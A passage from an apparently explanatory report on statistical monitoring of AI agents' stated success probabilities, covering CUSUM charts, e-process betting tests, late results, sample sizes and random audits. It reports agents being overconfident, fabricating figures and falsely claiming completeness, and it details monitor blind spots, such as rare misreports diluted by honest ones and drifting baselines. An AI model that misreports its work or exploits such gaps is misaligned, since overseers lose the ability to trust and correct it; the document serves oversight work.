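The published CUSUM run lengths assume normally distributed errors, but a stated probability can produce only two errors on a task, one if the agent succeeds and one if it fails. When the agent states 80%, the scaled error is −0.5 for a success and +2 for a failure. With an allowance of 0.5, a success lowers the upper sum by 1 and a failure raises it by 1.5. For an honest agent that always states 80%, an exact calculation with a threshold of 5 gives an average of 212 tasks between false alarms. The published table gives 931 for a one-sided chart. If the agent states 80% but its true success rate is 60%, the chart takes about 23 tasks to raise the alarm.

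The problem is worse for the lower sum, which never leaves zero because each success adds 0.5 and the allowance removes 0.5. The chart therefore could not detect underconfidence even if the agent succeeded every time. An agent stating 80% can understate its chances by at most half a standard deviation, so an allowance of half that shift would be 0.25.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, avoid these difficulties by scoring each outcome with a likelihood ratio. The score compares how probable the outcome would be under a specified bias with how probable it would be if the stated probability were right. To detect overconfidence, the monitor might specify that the true odds of success are half the stated odds. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% means odds of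 4, and halving them gives a true chance of 67%.) If the stated probability is *p*, the scores are

failure: −ln(1 − *p*/2)

success: −ln(1 − *p*/2) − ln 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chart adds up the scores and restarts at zero whenever the sum would go negative. It needs no separate allowance, because the score of an honest agent is negative on average.

When the agent states 80%, a failure adds 0.51 and a success subtracts 0.18. At 99%, a failure adds 0.68, and no failure can add more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The earlier method of dividing errors by their standard deviations gave a failure at 99% a value of +9.9, which would set off a standard CUSUM by itself. With the likelihood-ratio score, one failure at near-certainty is only moderate evidence that the odds are half what the agent stated.

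The right threshold depends on the probabilities that the agent states. To get roughly 1,300 patients between false alarms, Steiner and Woodall needed a threshold of 1.7 when the expected death rate was 1% and 3.4 when it was 10%. Franck and colleagues recalculate the threshold at every step. They simulate thousands of outcomes from the stated probabilities and set the threshold so that a fixed share of the simulated sums exceed it. The threshold then adjusts when an agent moves from easy tasks to hard ones, as long as its stated probabilities remain right.

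In tests with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a chart designed to detect doubled odds went an average of 234 predictions between false alarms. It detected a doubling after 37 predictions, and a matching chart detected a halving after 38. Agents' biases on coding tasks can be much larger. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average but succeeded 35% of the time. These percentages correspond to odds of 2.7 and 0.54, a fivefold difference.

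The method can also find some errors that cancel in a running sum. Franck and colleagues add a second pair of charts for probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Suppose an agent states 60% when the true probability is 69%, and 40% when it is 31%. If both cases occur equally often, the agent's mean error is zero. A chart for insufficiently extreme probabilities would eventually detect the distortion. In a simulation with a distortion of this size, detection took an average of 43 predictions. The hard-easy effect produces errors of this kind.

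The table compares the statistics on the ten-task example, in which the agent states 80% each time and succeeds six times. It gives each signal after the tenth task for two possible orders of successes and failures. The MAD in the smoothed-error signal starts at its expected value of 0.32.

| Statistic | Alarm limit | Failures on tasks 3, 5, 8 and 10 | Failures on tasks 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
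| Running sum | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Smoothed error, *a* = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The running sum raises an alarm in both cases, even though an honest agent would do as badly or worse about 12% of the time. The CUSUM raises one only when the failures are consecutive. This distinction is reasonable because an honest agent has about a 1% chance of failing four times in a row in ten tasks.

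### Sudden, constant and slowly growing bias

The CUSUM chart is for detecting a sudden change, such as a model update that makes an agent overconfident. The monitor estimates the usual error from earlier reports, subtracts it from each new error, and sets the allowance at half the smallest change that would matter to the user. Grundy and colleagues tested a similar procedure on forecasts of parcel deliveries at a Royal Mail office. Like most people monitoring an AI agent, they had only the errors, not the forecasts or the method behind them. With July to October as the baseline, their chart detected the start of the Christmas peak on December 2.

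Testing each error separately can detect very large changes faster than a standard CUSUM. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, an article from the statistics software company JMP, puts the threshold at about 2.5 standard deviations. But separate testing only works for reports whose errors vary widely in size, such as a predicted score on a whole problem set. It doesn't work for single pass-or-fail tasks, because one failure at a stated 80% chance of success is never unusual.

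Grundy and colleagues' chart treats any bias in the training period as normal, so it cannot detect a constant bias that was already present then. To find out whether an agent has been overconfident all along, the monitor has to compare the agent's errors with zero. The simplest method is to choose the number of reports in advance and then measure how many standard deviations the sum of the scaled errors is from zero (1.6 in the ten-task example). This weights every report equally, which is an advantage when the bias has not changed. The test can be run only once, after the last report, so continual checking needs a method designed for it, such as an e-process.

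A CUSUM measured from zero can also detect constant bias, and it does so faster with a head start, meaning that its sum starts above zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* reports Lucas and Crosier's finding that a head start makes little difference when there is no bias. For the agent that states 80%, starting the upper sum at 2.5 cuts the average delay in detecting a true rate of 60% from 23 tasks to 17, while the gap between false alarms shrinks only from 212 tasks to 196.

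A slowly growing bias calls for a small allowance, because the upper sum does not build steadily until the bias exceeds the allowance. If an agent's bias grows by 0.01 standard deviations per report and there is no noise, the standard chart (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) reaches its threshold at report 82. A chart with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 10 reaches its threshold at report 70, and its false alarms are less than half as frequent. Noise would make both alarms earlier. The R package described in Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024) can calculate run lengths under this kind of drift with noise included.

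The baseline also has to stay fixed, or it will absorb the drift. Franck and colleagues note that software for detecting drift in machine learning most often measures each value against the average of everything so far. With a steadily growing bias, that average rises half as fast as the bias, so the adjusted errors show only half of the growth. An exponentially smoothed baseline is worse. With a constant of 0.1, it trails the growing bias by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the adjusted error stays at that level however large the true bias becomes. This is below the allowances of both charts in the example, so neither would register the bias.

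Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed models with alarms of this kind, but warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn or drift. A monitor can reset the baseline after a known change, such as a new model version or type of task, and keep a second chart measured from zero. The chart with the reset baseline will detect changes since the last reset, and the chart measured from zero will still show a bias that has grown across several resets.

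## Testing after every report without losing control of false alarms

A test that compares the sum of an agent's scaled errors with zero is valid only once, at a point chosen in advance. Repeating it after every report would eventually raise an alarm about almost any honest agent. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the monitor can check after every report, indefinitely, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The drawbacks are that detection is somewhat slower and the method needs modification when results arrive late.

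### What repeated checking does to an ordinary test

A single significance test at the 5% level wrongly flags one honest agent in twenty, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent and normally distributed, running a two-sided test after every report gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm within ten reports, 37% within a hundred and 53% within a thousand. The chance keeps rising toward 100% because the sum of the errors, divided by its standard deviation, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

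Looking at the data informally causes the same problem. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year, notices after six months that it looks strongly biased, and runs the test then. The result is invalid because the data determined when the test took place. But if the forecaster waits the full year and the bias changes direction halfway through, the errors may cancel and the test may find nothing. Anyone who reads an agent's reports every day faces the same choice between an invalid early test and a later one that may miss the bias.

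Dividing the 5% false-alarm allowance among a planned number of checks keeps the overall false-alarm rate under control but makes each check much less sensitive. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated this loss of sensitivity for a test on an agent's last 20 answers. A single check has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 24 percentage points from 80% accuracy. If 67 checks share the 5%, the fall must be about 38 points for a check to have the same chance of detecting it. The monitor must also know in advance how many checks there will be.

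### Betting against the agent

The e-process comes from a different way of measuring evidence. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) describes an imaginary gambler who bets on the observations at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis under test were true. The gambler's winnings measure the evidence against that hypothesis. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) traces the idea back to at least the 1970s and to John Kelly's 1956 work on how a gambler can make a fortune grow exponentially.

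Here the agent sets the odds. If it states a 73% chance of success, a gambler who suspects overconfidence bets on failure at the odds this implies. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after each task

wealth = previous wealth × (1 + *b*(*p* − *y*))

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so *p* − *y* is the familiar signed error. The stake, *b*, sets how strongly the wealth responds to each error, and the monitor has to fix it before the outcome is known. With a stake of 1, a success multiplies the wealth by *p* and a failure multiplies it by 1 + *p*. When the agent states 73%, each success therefore costs the gambler 27% of the wealth, and each failure adds 73%.

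If the agent's 73% is right, the expected factor is

0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 1.73 = 1

and the same is true for any probability and any stake:

*p* × (1 − *b*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *p*) × (1 + *bp*) = 1

On average, the gambler breaks even against a calibrated agent and loses against an underconfident one. Statisticians call products of this form test martingales, and Durand and Wintenberger (2025) study them in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*.

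The calculation works without normal errors, an estimate of the MAD or equally difficult tasks, and the agent can state a different probability each time. But each probability must be right given everything known when the agent stated it. Suppose an agent always says 73% and splits its work evenly between two code repositories, succeeding on 90% of tasks in one and 56% in the other. Its reports are right on average, yet with a stake of 1, about 46 tasks in a row from the second repository would raise the wealth from 1 to 20. The agent really is overconfident in that repository, but a user who cares only about the overall average would consider this a false alarm.

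### Why the alarm limit is 20

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how often luck alone can make a gambler rich. If the wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow, then

probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* ≤ *α*

For a 5% false alarm limit, *α* is 0.05 and the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20. Suppose that every gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stops on reaching 20. If more than one in twenty got there, the average wealth of all the gamblers would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Because the inequality covers the whole history of the process, the monitor can check the wealth after every report, stop at any time or continue longer than planned.

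Take an agent that always says 73% and succeeds 35% of the time, like GPT-5.2-Codex's averages on SWE-bench Pro. With a stake of 1, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.35 × ln 0.73 + 0.65 × ln 1.73 ≈ 0.25

per task. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after roughly 12 tasks. (The exact average is closer to 13, because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.) The earliest possible alarm is after six failures in a row, which take the wealth to 26.8.

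In the earlier example of an agent that states 80% and succeeds on six of ten tasks, the wealth ends at 0.8⁶ × 1.8⁴, or 2.75. No order of the results would have raised an alarm, because the highest the wealth could reach is 10.5, when all four failures come first. The running-sum signal did raise an alarm on the same ten tasks.

The two statistics are still closely related. The logarithm of 1 + *x* is never greater than *x*, so the logarithm of the wealth never exceeds the stake times the sum of the signed errors. With a stake of 1, the alarm cannot go off until the agent's stated probabilities have exceeded its successes by a total of at least 3. The e-process is in effect a running sum with a deduction for noise, and this deduction makes it safe to check after every report.

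### Choosing the stake

Any stake fixed in advance keeps false alarms under control, provided it cannot make the wealth negative, but a poor choice can leave the monitor unable to detect a real bias. If the agent's true success rate is *q*, the wealth grows fastest with

*b* = (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

which is about 1.9 in the example. The table shows how several stakes perform for an agent that always says 73%. The figures are ln 20 divided by the average growth per task, so true averages are slightly longer.

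| Stake | Tasks to alarm, true success rate 35% | True success rate 60% | True success rate 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35 | 119 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | over 3,000 |
| 1 | 12 | 98 | wealth shrinks |
| 1.9 | 10 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks |

With a stake of 1, the wealth shrinks on average whenever the true success rate is above about 64%. The test could therefore never detect an agent that is five or even nine points overconfident, unless a run of early failures triggered the alarm. With a small stake, the test eventually detects such an agent but is slow to detect a badly overconfident one.

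When the size of the bias is unknown, a monitor can divide the initial wealth among several stakes and add up the results. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) describes the general form of this mixture. If half the wealth goes on a stake of 0.25 and half on a stake of 1, either half can set off the alarm by growing to 40 times its starting value. Detecting the agent with a 35% success rate then takes at most about 15 tasks instead of 12, and the test can still detect a bias of five points.

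The stake can also depend on earlier results, as long as it does not depend on the one still to come. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives a formula by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that approximates the best stake from past data:

next stake = sum of errors so far / (1 + sum of squared errors so far)

If the formula gives a negative number, the stake is zero. The stake also has a maximum, which can be set no higher than 0.5. After the ten tasks in the 80% example, the errors sum to 2.0 and their squares sum to 2.8, so the formula gives 2.0 / 3.8 = 0.53 and the stake is capped at 0.5.

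The maximum stake of 0.5 also prevents any single task from reducing the wealth by more than half. With a stake of 1, one success on a task that the agent gave no chance would reduce the wealth to zero. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) warns that a gambler who loses everything can never recover, whatever the later evidence. The method also limits the influence of a failure on a task that the agent was nearly certain would succeed. A failure at a stated 99%, which counted +9.9 as a scaled error, multiplies the wealth by only 1.99 even with a stake of 1.

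### The mirror test for under-reporting

To test for underconfidence, the gambler bets on success, which reverses the sign of the error:

wealth = previous wealth × (1 + *b*(*y* − *p*))

With a stake of 1, a success multiplies the wealth by 2 − *p* and a failure by 1 − *p*. An agent that states 20% and succeeds 40% of the time would set off the alarm after about 30 tasks. An agent that states 80% and always succeeds would set it off on the seventeenth task, since each success raises the wealth by a fifth. A CUSUM chart with the usual allowance of 0.5 would never detect that second agent.

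In this test, the danger comes from high stated probabilities, because a gambler with a stake of 1 would lose everything on a failure at a stated 100%. A lower stake again prevents this.

A monitor that runs both tests with a limit of 20 has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. Raising both limits to 40 lowers this to at most 5%. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) also allows averaging the two wealths and raising an alarm when the average reaches 20. This is slightly better because the alarm comes no later than it would if the monitor waited for either wealth to reach 40. The average does not show the direction of the bias, so the monitor should also display the two wealths separately.

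### Results that arrive late

A slow result causes a problem only when the agent makes new forecasts before it arrives. This happens when an agent works on several tasks at once or starts new tasks while earlier ones await review.

Suppose a calibrated agent says 73% for each of two tasks that run on the same server, and a fault on the server would make both fail. The two outcomes are then always the same. With a stake of 1, the expected product of the two factors is

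0.73 × 0.73² + 0.27 × 1.73² ≈ 1.20

so the gambler can expect a 20% profit from an agent whose probabilities are right. If the agent had known the first result, it could have revised its second forecast, and the bet would have been fair again. With six such tasks, the agent has a 27% chance of failing all of them, which would take the wealth past 20. The simple product is therefore no longer valid, and the false alarm rate can be far above 5%.

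The order in which results arrive can cause another error. If failures arrive sooner than successes, a monitor that updates the wealth as results come in may process six failures before the first success. The monitor should instead process the tasks in the order their forecasts were made.

Arnold and colleagues repair the product by splitting the tasks into separate series. Suppose each task's result is known by the time the agent makes its forecast for the fifth task after it. The monitor then keeps five wealths, one for tasks 1, 6, 11 and so on, another for tasks 2, 7, 12 and so on, and averages them. Within each series, every result is known before the next forecast. Detection can be slower, because each series receives only a fifth of the tasks. In the 73% example, the average could take up to about 60 tasks to reach 20, compared with 12 for the simple product.

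Even then, an alarm the first time the average reaches 20 is not quite valid, because results in one series may give information about open tasks in another. Arnold and colleagues describe three ways around this:

- The monitor can wait for the next four results and raise the alarm only if the average is still at least 20.
- It can compare the average of the highest wealth each series has reached with a higher limit. For *h* series, the limit rises by a factor of *e* × ln *h*, where *e* is about 2.72. With five series it is about 87, and detection in the example could take up to about 90 tasks.
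- It can reduce the average by the worst factor that any open bet could still produce.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, call the last method potentially very conservative because a factor near zero would nearly eliminate the evidence. But with a fixed stake of 0.5, no factor can be below 0.5, so the correction is equivalent to raising the limit from 20 to at most 40. For five overlapping forecasts, this requires much less evidence than a limit of 87.

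Grob and colleagues used the higher limit to test forecasts of inflation up to twelve months ahead. Their method estimates its bets from earlier data, so it makes no bets on the first ten results in each series. With twelve series, this excludes 120 months of forecasts, out of at most 175 for the euro area. An agent monitor with a fixed stake can bet from the first report.

Some users want to publish the strength of the evidence at any moment as well as raise alarms. For this purpose, *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) proposes applying a function that reduces each series' highest wealth enough to make the result valid, then averaging. Choe and Ramdas measured the loss of power on a different problem, detecting changes in a random sequence. Where the gap was largest, the corrected method detected the change in 65% of simulations, compared with 84% for an uncorrected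 average, which does not control false alarms. In a simulation of overlapping forecasts, evidence grew faster with the higher-limit method, so that method is better if the only aim is to raise an alarm.

When an agent starts tasks in batches, a simpler solution is to treat each batch as one bet on the batch's average error. For a calibrated agent, that average has an expected value of zero however closely the tasks are related, so the product stays valid as long as the monitor has all the batch's results before the agent makes its next forecasts. With batches of five unrelated tasks and a stake of 1, the 73% example needs about ten batches, or 50 tasks.

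### Whether a bias exists and whether it has changed

Someone who has just started using an agent first needs to know whether its reports are biased at all. This requires a test against zero, because an agent that is biased from its first report has no honest baseline. Xie, by contrast, describes the central question for a deployed language model as whether its behavior has changed.

The e-process compares stated probabilities directly with outcomes, so it needs no baseline. For the agent that reports a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time, it would detect the bias after about 12 tasks, even if the bias was there from the start.

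The e-process is much slower to detect a change after a long honest period. With a stake of 1 and a calibrated agent that says 73%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.08 per task on average, so after 100 tasks the wealth is about 0.0003. If an update then cuts the success rate to 35%, the gambler first has to win back the losses, and the alarm takes about 45 tasks instead of the 12 it would take without the honest period. A surgeon's good record delays an alarm in a running total for the same reason.

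A monitor can prevent this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the logarithm of the wealth into a CUSUM chart. The reset also removes Ville's guarantee. If monitoring never stops, an honest agent will eventually set off the alarm, and the limit controls only how long this takes on average. A limit of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 reports before a false alarm, and a limit of 500 guarantees at least 500. With a limit of 500, the monitor would detect the drop to 35% in about 25 tasks, no matter how long the agent had been honest.

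The monitor can run both versions on the same errors. An alarm from the process that never resets is evidence that the agent has been overconfident at some point since monitoring began. An alarm from the restarted process suggests recent overconfidence, but it does not by itself show that the agent has changed, because an agent that was overconfident from the start would also trigger it.

To test whether a known bias has grown, the monitor can subtract the usual error, *m*, from each new one:

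wealth = previous wealth × (1 + *b*(*p* − *m* − *y*))

For the agent that says 73% and normally succeeds 35% of the time, *m* is 0.38. The test in effect compares outcomes with a corrected forecast of 35%. If the agent's success rate fell to 15%, a stake of 1 would produce an alarm after about 31 tasks. The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the agent's usual bias is no larger than *m*. An estimate of this agent's bias from 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so the monitor should choose a value of *m* from the upper end of the plausible range.

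Bias can also be intermittent. Grob and colleagues found their forecasting models were badly calibrated mainly in certain periods. One family of models was overconfident in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes, but the growth of the wealth showed when they occurred.

### Sequential tests on language models and agents

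Researchers have applied sequential tests to language models with mixed results. The studies below tested outputs, behavior or accuracy instead of an agent's reports about its own work, so their detection rates do not carry over directly, but they do show what a sequential test needs in practice.

The clearest success came from a test for changes in a model's behavior. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) sent the same prompts to an original model and a possibly altered one and scored every reply for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, then bet on the difference between the two sets of scores. To create altered models, the researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each.

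With a 5% false alarm limit, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials of up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of replies came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of trials. Richter and colleagues also added a tolerance setting, which divides each factor by a number slightly above 1 so that trivial differences do not make the wealth grow.

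This design tests for change without a stored baseline. Since both models receive the same prompts, a shift to harder prompts does not look like a change in the model. After an update, an agent's owner could do the same by running the old version alongside the new one for a while. The test would not detect a bias that both versions share.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses an e-process to stop failing agents early. After each step of a task, a separate model scores how well the work is going. The test combines, by multiplication, the evidence that the scores look more like those of failed runs than successful ones. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

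E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, with an allowed false alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the scores directly caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. On a mathematics set, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

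Nobody knows the exact distribution of scores for successful and failed runs, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimated the evidence from a few hundred labeled runs. With these estimates, the limit of 1/*α* sometimes allowed too many false alarms, so they used the labeled runs to set the limit as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this replaces Ville's exact guarantee with one that holds with high probability. At a 5% false-alarm limit, their settings require at least 116 successful runs for calibration. The 5% applies to each run separately, so an agent with 1,000 successful runs could have about 50 of them stopped by mistake. An e-process on stated probabilities needs no calibration data, because the agent supplies the odds.

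Calibration was also the weak point of the monitor in Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The monitor learned the normal pattern of healthy runs from records of each step, such as the text, the tools used and the time taken, and a CUSUM chart accumulated departures from that pattern. It detected 48% to 100% of cases where agents were stuck in loops across the datasets, but only 0% to 20% of cases where an agent had received the wrong document. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small model and applied it to another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs little better than chance. Recalibrating it on the second model raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.89.

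The monitor caught only one of three naturally occurring fabrications. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the monitor may have missed the other two because an agent that invents a figure can otherwise behave normally. A simple program that recalculated the agent's totals from the tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with a 17% false alarm rate. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the program's detection rate to 96%. When records can show whether a claim is true, checking them will probably work better than looking for unusual behavior.

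Şenol's study had no healthy period from which to learn normal performance. Three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each tracked changing quantities, such as stock in a warehouse, through 100-turn conversations. With the whole conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. Because performance deteriorated in the conversations meant to define normal, in most configurations no alarm limit on accuracy met the 5% target for false alarms.

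Signals computed without knowing the right answers gave no useful warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong account of the situation and kept repeating it.

To remove the early collapse, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state and made the questions harder at set points. A CUSUM chart on average accuracy over the last 20 turns detected 6 of 18 changing conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. Detection was low partly because the chart could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes came at turn 34. A later version that used each answer directly detected 14 and 15 of the 18, but it raised alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanging conversations.

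The other limitation was that one conversation contained too little data. In simulations, a single stream of 100 answers had an 80% chance of revealing a fall in accuracy only if the fall was about 50 percentage points, while the real changes were between 10 and 30. Combining six conversations turn by turn reduced the detectable fall to about 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to about 10. On the real data, charts of six combined conversations detected all three patterns of change in both Llama and Gemma. Each model had only two unchanging groups to test for false alarms, and one of Gemma's two set off the alarm. Even if neither group had set it off, the result would have been consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

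## How many reports it takes to detect a bias

The number of tasks needed to detect a bias depends on the size of the bias and the scatter of the errors, and a monitor's owner can calculate it before collecting any data. A bias of 38 points, which Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex, usually shows up within about a dozen tasks, while a bias of 2 points takes nearly 4,000.

### The sample-size formula

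Suppose a monitor waits for *n* independent reports and then tests once whether the mean signed error is above zero. If single errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the mean of *n* errors has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*, called its standard error. An unbiased agent's mean is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero 5% of the time, so the monitor puts its alarm limit there. A biased agent's mean passes that limit 80% of the time if the bias is 0.842 standard errors beyond it. The smallest bias that the test detects with 80% power is therefore

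bias = (1.645 + 0.842) × *σ* / √*n*

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 6.18 × *σ*² / bias²

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the equivalent formula for comparing two language models. Miller tests for differences in both directions, which raises the constant from 6.18 to 7.85.

If an agent states the same probability on every task, *σ* is at most 0.5, and it equals 0.5 when half the tasks succeed. The table uses *σ* = 0.5.

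| Bias | Reports needed | At 20 tasks a week | At 200 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 points | 11 | about half a week | under a day |
| 10 points | 155 | 8 weeks | under a week |
| 5 points | 618 | 31 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 points | about 3,900 | nearly 4 years | 19 weeks |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of reports needed to detect it. At 20 tasks a week, detecting a 2-point bias would take four years. Few agents will stay on one model version that long, so a bias that small is undetectable in practice.

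The first row needs some care because the formula assumes that the mean error is normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that assumption with fewer than a few hundred data points. PNNL's *One-Sample t-Test Design*, a guide to environmental sampling, adds a small-sample term to the formula, here 1.35 reports. For stated probabilities, an exact calculation is easy. Suppose an agent states a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time. With eleven tasks, the monitor can raise an alarm at six or more failures, which gives a false alarm rate of 4.9% and a power of 85%. With twelve tasks, six or more failures would be too common for a calibrated agent, so the limit has to rise to seven, and the power drops to 79%.

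Measuring direction alone takes relatively few reports. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated tests based on expected calibration error, which is unsigned. Those tests needed over 10,000 predictions to detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. The signed mean needs less data because it is a single number, but it misses errors that cancel out.

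Continual checking requires more data than a one-time test. For an agent that says 73% and succeeds 68% of the time, the one-time test needs about 505 tasks. An e-process with a stake of 0.25 takes about 490 on average, but it needs roughly 700 for an 80% chance of an alarm. The average delay, which Gardner's simulations measure, is therefore too optimistic for planning. Capping the stake also sets a minimum number of reports. By Durand and Wintenberger's bound, an e-process with stakes of at most 0.5 needs at least 16 reports to detect a steady error of 38 points.

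### Rare misreports

Suppose an agent is honest in 95% of its reports and inflates the other 5% by 50 points. The honest reports dilute the inflated ones, so the mean bias is only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. By the formula, detecting that bias takes about 2,470 reports, or more than two years at 20 tasks a week.

If a record can settle whether a single claim is true, checking claims directly is much faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes random audits of how well researchers understand work done with AI, and calculates how many it takes to find at least one failure. The chance of finding one in *k* audits is

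1 − (1 − failure rate)ᵏ

At a failure rate of 5%, 14 audits give a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, 45 give 90% and 90 give 99%. An 80% chance takes 32 audits, compared with 2,470 reports for the test of the mean. This comparison holds only for claims that a log can disprove, such as "I read every file". It does not hold for stated probabilities, because a single failure cannot disprove them.

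When misreports are common, a few checks are usually enough to find one. In the runs by Smyth and colleagues, 36% of reviews contained an explicit false claim of completeness, so four random checks would have found at least one 83% of the time.

One false claim shows that false claims occur, but not that they are frequent. If the owner accepts that 1% of reports will contain an honest mistake, the monitor has to count false claims. If it audits 82 reports and raises an alarm at three or more false claims, an agent with a 1% rate of false claims sets off the alarm 4.9% of the time, and an agent with a 5% rate sets it off 78% of the time. Audits also become slow at detecting rates below 5%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out an audit procedure for AI research agents, calculates that 96 independent runs would reveal an event with a 1% rate only 62% of the time.

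Comparing two rare rates takes far more data than finding a single case. In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined benchmarks of prompts designed to provoke harmful output. To detect a halving of a 1% failure rate with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models. The formula above reproduces this figure if *σ*² is the sum of the two models' variances:

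6.18 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,680

The variances are tiny, but so is the half-point difference. None of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined had 80% power for this comparison, and the largest, with 2,100 prompts, had 59%. Testing one model against a known rate of 1% would take about 2,000 prompts.

Rare failures also make it harder to check an agent's confidence. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that a miscalibration as large as the failure rate becomes detectable only when the expected number of failures reaches about one. If an agent improves from a 10% failure rate to 1%, a monitor therefore needs about 100 results instead of 10 before it can begin to check the agent's confidence.

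### Several reports on one task

The formula counts independent reports. If an agent makes *m* reports on each task and the errors within a task have a correlation of *r*, the number of reports needed grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten reports per task and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so detecting a 10-point bias takes about 850 reports instead of 155. Those 850 reports cover 85 tasks, so collecting ten reports per task instead of one reduces the number of tasks needed by less than half, from 155 to 85. Collecting even more reports per task could not reduce it below about 77.

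A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models to judge each answer in a set ten times. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools. Both studies measured correlations between judgements or results, not between signed errors. The signed errors of identical forecasts of one outcome have a correlation of 1.

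For a fixed number of runs, covering more tasks is better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which differences between tasks account for most of the variance. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten.

Even a weak correlation between scores in the same group can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgements, had 8,387 scores from 63 items. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but with about 133 scores per item the design effect was nearly 10, so the scores were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. Miller found that standard errors on a reading test were about three times too small when the calculation ignored that several questions shared a passage. Correcting an error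 of that size raises the required number of questions about ninefold.

Tasks from one code repository can form a group in the same way, so an agent that works in four repositories may give the monitor only four groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence that the usual corrections understate uncertainty with so few groups, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation well. A cautious owner would plan with a correlation from the high end of the plausible range.

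### Monitoring many agents

If a company tests 200 honest agents at the 5% level, it should expect ten false alarms. If it then investigated only the ten flagged agents, it would find a convincing-looking excess of errors in each one.

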